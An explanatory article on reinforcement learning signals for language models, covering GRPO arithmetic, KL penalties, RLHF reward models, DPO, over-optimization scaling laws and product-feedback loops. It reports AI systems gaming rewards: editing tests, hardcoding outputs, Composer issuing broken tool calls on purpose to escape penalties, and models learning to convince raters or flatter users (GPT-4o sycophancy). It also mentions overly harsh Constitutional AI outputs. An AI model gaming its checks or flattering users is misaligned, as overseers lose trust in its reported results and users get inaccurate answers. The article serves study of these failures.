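# Training signals and feedback loops in reinforcement learning for general language-model capabilities

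## What a training signal is and how it changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something rates what it did, and an update makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training, after a model has been trained on a large amount of text. The ratings come from people who compare answers, other models that grade them, programs that check results, the outcomes of a model's actions on a computer, and sometimes the model being trained.

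A training signal is any information about the quality of a model's output that developers use to change its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. The changed model then produces new outputs, which are scored in turn, so training runs as a feedback loop. Researchers disagree about whether such loops build new and general abilities or mostly make the model more reliable at things it could already do. Much of that disagreement depends on how a score becomes a change in weights.

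### Copying text and learning from scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the policy, from the prompt to the final answer or last action. The reward is a number assigned to a rollout, or to part of one, that training is meant to increase.

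Pre-training supplies the starting point, a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, training raises the probability of the actual next token at each position. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, illustrates the result with Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the name George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, replied in two sentences and stopped.

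Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pre-training, but on different text. Developers collect prompts with good responses written by people or other models, and train the network to predict those responses token by token. The model learns the question-and-answer format and some skills. But developers need good responses before they can train on them, and those responses alone don't show the model what to avoid.

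In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the responses and a scorer rates them, so training doesn't require example answers written in advance. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. Each update takes tokens from some source of text, computes the change in weights that would make each token more likely, and multiplies that change by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the source is a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the source is the current policy and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be large, small or negative.

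Where the answers come from matters even without negative coefficients. *DeepSeekMath* trained a small model only on correct answers, sampled either from the starting model or from the policy as it changed. The two methods did about equally well early on, when the policy still resembled the starting model. Later, sampling from the changing policy did clearly better on both benchmarks.

### One update, step by step

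Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a mathematics question whose correct answer is known. A checker gives the two correct samples a reward of 1 each and the six wrong ones a reward of 0.

The rewards alone are a crude guide, because a correct answer to an easy question says less about the answer than a correct answer to a hard one. So the algorithm compares each reward with an average, and the difference, usually after some rescaling, is the advantage. The policy gradient then gives the direction in which to move the weights:

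$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

θ stands for the weights, J for the expected reward, A for the advantage, and π for the probability that the policy gives to token a after the text s. The term with the logarithm is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled token more likely. As Lambert explains it, the formula multiplies this direction by a measure of how good the outcome was, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting an average reduces noise without biasing the result, provided the average does not depend on the answer in question.

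Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard choice in the early 2020s, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to come. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of G answers to the same question and uses the group's own statistics:

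$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With two correct answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two positive values and six negative values add to zero.

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If a correct answer contains unnecessary steps, the update reinforces them too. It takes many rollouts for the updates to reinforce the useful steps more than the unnecessary ones.

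Suppose that, in a correct answer, the policy was choosing between two tokens, "7" with a probability of 20% and "9" with 80%, and sampled "7". If an update could change the raw scores behind these probabilities directly, with a step size of 0.1, an advantage of +1.73 would raise the probability of "7" to 24.8%. In a wrong answer, an advantage of −0.58 would lower it to 18.6%. Real updates are far smaller (*DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of one millionth), and they change weights that all tokens share. Raising the probability of "7" here therefore also shifts probabilities in answers to very different questions, which is how training on one task can help or harm another.

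Developers often take up to four such steps on one batch of rollouts before they sample again, so the later steps update a policy that differs slightly from the one that produced the batch. PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit overshooting. They track the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and once that ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the update is pushing it, the token's gradient becomes zero. In the example, the probability of "7" rose from 20% to 24.8%, a ratio of 1.24, so "7" would contribute no gradient in a second step on the same batch.

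If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, calls these zero-variance groups. They take as much computing to generate as any others but contribute nothing to the gradient. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives their frequency. If the policy solves a question with probability p, the answers in a group of G are all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 10% at p = 0.25, but 85% at p = 0.02 or p = 0.98. At p = 0, no sampling schedule helps. A grader that gives partial credit produces fewer exact ties, but with all-or-nothing rewards, the useful questions are those the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

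Developers select tasks that produce a mix of rewards within a group. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection, describes cutting a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million, favoring tasks on which rewards within a group were neither mostly zero nor mostly full. The team also checked why a task looked too hard, since a broken test environment produces the same zeros as a difficult problem.

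Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong more weight than their raw reward differences warrant. One correct answer in a group of eight gets +2.65, whereas each correct answer in an evenly split group gets only +1.00. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. Lambert notes that a hard question with a single success then counts for less, even though that success may be the most useful one for the policy to learn from.

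### Staying near the starting point

A policy that chases reward without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[r\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

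where the divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the frozen copy's probability. It is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β sets how much reward a given amount of drift must earn.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the best policy under this objective multiplies the frozen copy's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). A strong penalty (a large β) therefore limits real improvement along with every other change. If the frozen copy is right 25% of the time, the best policy is right 48% of the time at β = 1, 71% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1, where the penalty has little effect.

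PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04. According to Lambert, the penalty has become less common as developers have moved from rewards that imitate human preference to rewards from automatic checks, and many training programs now turn it off. This is probably because a fixed check of an answer is harder to fool than a learned model of human preference.

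### Counting successes

Researchers report the results of this training as pass rates. Pass@1 is average single-attempt accuracy, and pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k can be high even when pass@1 is very low. For example, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails a hundred independent attempts with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so its pass@100 on that problem is about 87%.

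This arithmetic applies to individual problems, not to averages across them. If a model solves half the problems in a benchmark 4% of the time and never solves the other half, its pass@1 is again 2%, but its pass@100 is only about 49%. Two models with equal pass@1 can therefore have very different pass@k, and reinforcement learning can raise one figure while the other stays the same or falls.

Estimating pass@k needs some care. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting a measured pass@1 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives values that are consistently too low. The remedy is to draw n attempts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts picked from the n include at least one of them:

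$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 attempts are correct, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is just under 0.95.

### Four questions about a signal

The update rule takes any number as a reward. Training signals differ in where that number comes from and what it tracks, and four questions cover most of these differences.

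The score may come from a person, a model trained to predict people's choices, a language model acting as judge, a test suite, the final state of a computer after the task, or the policy itself. The source largely determines how many resources scoring takes and which tasks can be scored.

Even rare scoring errors do more damage than their rate suggests, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers eight correct rollouts scored by a grader that flips each verdict independently at a fixed rate. The group should produce no gradient, but the chance that the scores differ is 15% at an error rate of 2%, 34% at 5%, and 57% at 10%. If one of the eight gets a zero, its advantage is −2.47 and each of the others gets +0.35. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one above.) The update then pushes the policy strongly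 away from a correct answer because of a grading error. Random errors partly cancel over many groups, but errors that always favour the same sort of answer do not, and the policy can learn to produce that sort of answer.

An outcome reward is one number for the final result, shared by every token in the rollout, while a process reward scores the steps along the way. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones, so a bad third step lowers the advantage of every token up to the end of that step, but not of the tokens after it. Process rewards give more information about where a rollout went wrong, but they require a way to judge individual steps.

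Training signals differ in whether the score depends on the model being trained. An answer key gives the same verdict on an answer whatever the model's weights are. If the policy grades its own work, the grades shift with every update, and without an outside check to correct them, the loop is closed. In one intermediate arrangement, *DeepSeekMath* also tried retraining its reward model, the network that scored answers, on the policy's latest answers mixed with 10% older data. The reward model therefore changed along with the policy, but its training labels still depended on whether the answers were correct.

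### The reward as a proxy

The reward stands in for a goal that the trainer cannot measure directly. For example, a company wants software that works, but the reward records only whether the tests pass. The gradient formula includes the reward but not the goal, so an update strengthens any behavior that raised the reward. Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure.

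Models often do this in mundane ways. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists models that edit the tests, write the expected outputs straight into the program, or exploit weaknesses in the grading software. For software and terminal tasks, its developers had a model judge examine the final code of rollouts that had passed. A flagged rollout received no more reward than a failed attempt of the same length. The developers had to update the judge's criteria during the run as the policy learned new exploits.

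Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies that choose actions with some probability, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives everything the same score. So for practically any useful proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The theorem does not establish whether training from a given starting point will find that change.

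A later paper, *Correlated Proxies* (2024), defines hacking relative to an ordinary base policy. A proxy is good if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. In the paper's traffic simulation, the base policy is typical human driving and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. A policy hacks the proxy if it scores well on the proxy but makes commutes longer than they were with human drivers.

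The definitions disagree in common cases. A coding model might pass the tests on 40% of tasks and truly solve 38% before training, then pass 70% and still solve 38% afterward. This is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, but not in the sense of *Correlated Proxies*, which would require the share truly solved to fall below 38%. If the model instead passes 70% and solves 60%, most of the gain is genuine and hacking may account for the rest. The reward curve rises the same way in all these cases, so distinguishing them requires a measure from outside the training loop.

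The correlation view also explains why designers use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. Their evidence that the proxy works comes from outputs they examined, which are roughly the kind the starting policy produces. As the policy moves further away, that evidence covers less of its output.

### The order of the stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, set out the usual recipe of the time. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. The second was to train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to give an answer a single score. The third was to train the language model with PPO against that reward model. The datasets were small by later standards. Lambert puts them at around 10,000 examples for the fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for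 PPO. Even so, human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs. It finished with a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers could be checked automatically. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made this kind of reinforcement learning the main part of training.

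The 2026 pipelines add stages at both ends. Beam's developers pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, then ran a "mid-training" phase on code, mathematics and long documents. Next, they ran a short supervised phase on filtered rollouts from an earlier version of the model, mainly to fix the format of answers and tool calls. The reinforcement learning stage used a GRPO-style method, generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, and took more computing time than pre-training. They trained two specialist models in this general way and merged them at the end.

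The later steps have no agreed order. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its own model, describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then distillation, in which the model learns from the token probabilities of specialist teachers. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts distillation before reinforcement learning, which uses reward models, automatic verifiers and task success together.

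The boundary between reinforcement learning and the training that precedes it has also blurred. Mid-training data now includes worked reasoning, so a model may have learned to reason at length before it receives its first reward. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) considers it unclear whether a true base model, with minimal ability of that kind, still exists. Comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning depend on what it had already learned in earlier stages.

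## Human preference as a reward

Much of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked against an answer key. Nobody can write a program that checks whether a condolence letter is tactful, but most people can read two versions and say which they prefer. Preference feedback consists of such choices, each recorded as a prompt, two answers, and the one a person picked. It measures what that person chose with the time and knowledge they had, but not directly whether the chosen answer is true or whether either answer is good.

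The method began in games and robot simulations, where programmers usually write the reward by hand. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues instead had a person compare two short clips of an agent's behavior. A network learned a reward that fit the person's choices, and the agent trained on that reward. Because people compare clips slowly, the system selected pairs for which the predictions of several copies of the network differed most. According to a 2019 survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions could be enough.

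Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the original human-written summary, and evaluators chose the better summary in each pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and PPO trained the policy against it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI extended this procedure, by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to customers' prompts to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labeling. About 57% of the prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which automatic checks handle badly.

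### From choices to a score

A reward model gives each answer a single number, or scalar. (Many developers now use a model judge instead, which assesses an answer in words first.) The Bradley–Terry formula connects the numbers to the choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A difference of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, a difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%.

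Training raises the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made. If the model scores the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, the formula gives the actual choice a probability of only 43%. The update then raises the first score and lowers the second, each in proportion to the remaining 57%. If the probability of the actual choice is already 95%, the update hardly changes the scores.

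The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result. A score of zero has no meaning of its own, and OpenAI shifted the scale so that the answers its labelers had written averaged zero. The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, the fitted scores for short and long answers are equal, just as they would be if nobody cared about length.

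InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers yield 36 pairs, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, so the team put all the pairs from one prompt into a single training example. The team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters because larger ones needed more compute and could be unstable to train.

Labelers whose choices OpenAI used for training agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whose choices it did not use, agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers in the Reddit project agreed about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of the labelers it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy.

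Disagreement between labelers limits the measured accuracy of any such scorer. If two interchangeable labelers agree on 72.6% of pairs, the best possible scorer matches an individual's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The limit is 84% if every pair is equally contentious, and 73% if some pairs are coin flips and the rest are obvious. Based on the agreement rate alone, InstructGPT's reward model could have been close to this limit or more than ten points below it.

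Even so, the signal was good enough to change the model substantially. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the same-sized GPT-3 it started from in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. Labelers who had contributed no training data favored the InstructGPT models at about the same rate as those who had.

### Training on comparisons directly

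Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons but skips the separate reward model. It starts from the objective that adds a KL penalty to the reward. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best policy under that objective multiplies the frozen copy's probability of each answer y by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

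$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the rescaling factor for prompt x. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

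Here y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The probabilities on the right all come from the policy or its frozen copy, so a developer can adjust the policy's weights until the formula fits the recorded choices.

With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one moves the prediction from 50% to only 53%. Reaching 73% takes a relative shift of e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. Because these are probabilities of whole answers, small changes per token are enough. If both answers run to 200 tokens, each token's probability has to rise by only about 2.5% in the chosen answer and fall by about 2.5% in the rejected one.

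*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported results as good as or better than those of PPO-based methods, with almost no hyperparameter tuning. In its basic form, the method learns from a fixed set of stored answers, so the policy gets no feedback on new answers it generates during training. The paper left open whether a policy trained this way could still over-optimize without an explicit reward model to exploit.

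### How quality rises and then falls

Over-optimization means pushing a proxy reward so far that true quality stops improving or gets worse. Measuring it with human raters would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy against the proxies and tracked its gold score.

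They measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constant a controls the early gains, and b controls how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at d ≈ 2.7, about 1.4 above the starting policy's score. By d ≈ 7.4 the gold score has fallen back to its starting value, while the proxy score may still be rising.

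The other optimization method was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. For this method, the curve was d(a − bd). Gao and colleagues fitted it to data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy models were more robust to optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models barely beat chance, and four passes over the same data gave no better gold score than one. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance and had an effect similar to stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

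For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must be worse among the answers that optimization favors. Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises quality, but by less than the proxy suggests. When quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the worse errors to the policy's drift away from the kind of answers people labeled before reinforcement learning. Even unlimited labels of the old kind may not lead to the best policy. The paper proposes retraining the reward model in stages, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the policy's current output. Developers can also collect fresh labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era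 of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each round.

Later work answered DPO's open question by showing that removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on models of three sizes, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Quality showed the same rise and fall, and the same formula fitted it. With a loose KL constraint, models often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse.

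The hump doesn't always appear. If a proxy is wrong by the same amount on every answer, it still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting by it can't do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and cites work that found other shapes, including steady improvement and immediate decline.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the data rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-log curve fitted very well, but a plain logarithm did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Both curves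 imply steeply diminishing returns. In the idealized square-root formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by data by only about a quarter. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so their results don't show how a policy behaves during training.

### Length, hidden errors and flattery

Among the hard cases, long answers are the easiest to measure. Raters often favor them, sometimes because they are more helpful and sometimes because they look thorough, and a comparison doesn't record the reason. Rafailov and colleagues cite a finding that models trained with DPO kept writing longer answers after their win rate had stopped rising. In their own tests, length explained much more of a 1-billion-parameter model's learned preferences than of larger models'. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse,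 presumably because length was only one of the features the model could exploit.

Errors that the rater can't see are more serious. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses experiments by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF substantially raised people's ratings of model performance, while true correctness stagnated or fell. The models had become better at convincing people. By contrast, on tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where the labeler can check the output against the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Preference feedback seems to improve accuracy where raters can check it, which they can do less often once models know more than they do.

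A rater can prefer flattery without making a mistake, because a person who enjoys being agreed with really does prefer the agreeable answer. Training with a reward model that predicts such choices perfectly could therefore still produce sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that, by its own account, validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the changes behind the update, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

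The tests OpenAI used to decide on the release also didn't measure sycophancy. The standard tests showed good results, and a small trial suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it, a decision it later called wrong. On the night of Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began fully reverting to the previous version. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

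This early account comes from the company itself and doesn't isolate how much the ratings contributed. But the trial of the new model relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward was meant to increase, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem.

### Feedback from products in use

Thumbs-up ratings are part of a feedback loop that doesn't require hired labelers. A company releases a model, records user feedback, trains the model on that feedback and releases the updated version.

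*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which of its Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the million training examples. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions from real users.

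They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with different weights on this reward, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 produced 9.7% more Love reactions than a weight of zero, and a weight of 0.3 produced 28% more. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. With too much optimization, models began ending their replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes penalized proper refusals, because users rarely give them Love reactions.

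Code suggestions offer a more practical signal, because the user either keeps the code or doesn't. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor uses this signal to train its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance then has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so the best policy shows nothing whenever the chance is below 25%. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update.

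The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted those it made at a 28% higher rate. That works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions per request (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

Acceptance is still a proxy. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favor many short, simple suggestions. The company added a measure of how many accepted characters users later kept.

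In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores:

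- Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer began issuing broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, and so escaped the penalty.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, and the rate of editing fell until the team changed the reward.

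The Cursor team argues that such tricks are harder to get away with when training with real users than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will notice. That is plausible for code, which eventually has to run, but less convincing for conversation, where users may like the behavior that is going wrong, as with GPT-4o. The team caught the drop in editing by watching a separate measurement, a kind of outside check that OpenAI lacked for sycophancy.

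Product feedback can shape training without serving as a reward. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor described sorting users' ratings and comments by type of weakness to guide new tests and harder training tasks. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the training of Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceXAI, included trillions of tokens capturing developers' work with coding agents. In these cases, users' behavior affects the tasks and text a model trains on, and other checks can supply the score.

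### Capability or usability

The best-known evidence on whether preference training makes a model more capable is a short appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to GPT-4's base model and to the model after RLHF. The averages were 73.7% and 74.0%. Individual exams moved much more:

| Exam (multiple choice) | Base model | After RLHF |
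|---|---|---|
| Chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of this is noise, since the gain in chemistry amounts to seven questions on a sixty-question paper. OpenAI concluded that the training did not substantially alter the base model's capability, which seems right for knowledge that multiple-choice questions can test. But the comparison left out written answers, where preference training should matter most, because OpenAI thought its method of collecting them would favor the model that followed instructions.

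InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when OpenAI added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, so part of its advantage was ability that GPT-3 already had and that a better prompt could bring out. Preference training also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing pre-training text into the updates. But InstructGPT followed some instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting.

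Newer comparisons between base and finished models rarely isolate the effect of training on human preferences. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that the effect of post-training on numerical forecasts depended on model size. But it used Meta's models for this comparison, and their post-training combined instruction tuning, safety filtering and RLHF, so the paper does not attribute the result to human preferences.

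The evidence suggests that training on human preferences mainly improves usability. Raters can only reward answers the policy already produces, and they judge mostly what they can see: whether an answer follows the request, how it reads, and whether it contains obvious errors. This can make a model far more useful without adding much to what it could already do with a good prompt. The same may not hold for other rewards. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied to a model partway through pre-training, raised pass@32 as well as pass@1.

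## Model judgement and rubrics as a reward

A model judge writes an assessment of an answer before scoring it, whereas a reward model returns only a number. Developers can give the judge written criteria, read its assessments, and change what it rewards by editing its instructions instead of collecting new comparisons.

A reward model and a judge can start from the same kind of network. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces a set of human comparisons, describes building both. The conventional reward model has a small added layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. The generative reward model, a judge trained for the purpose, keeps the text output and writes a critique and then a score. The generative approach failed with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter chat model but worked with a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before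 answering.

### From AI comparisons to trained judges

Early AI feedback kept the reward model and replaced only some of the human labelers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) trained an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without human labels for harmfulness. A model first criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers according to written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. The fine-tuned model then produced two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. For each pair, another language model answered a multiple-choice question about which answer was less harmful, using one of 16 principles drawn at random. Its probabilities for the two options became the label. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement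 learning.

In one variant, the labeling model reasoned step by step before choosing. This made its probabilities nearly 0 or 1, and the policy learned more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a score difference of only 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a 99% label.

With too much training, the policy became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. With human labels, the same correction would have required new comparisons.

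Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. But the comparison was uneven, because the people who supplied the older labels had rewarded evasive answers, while Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in the new test to prefer answers that engaged with the request.

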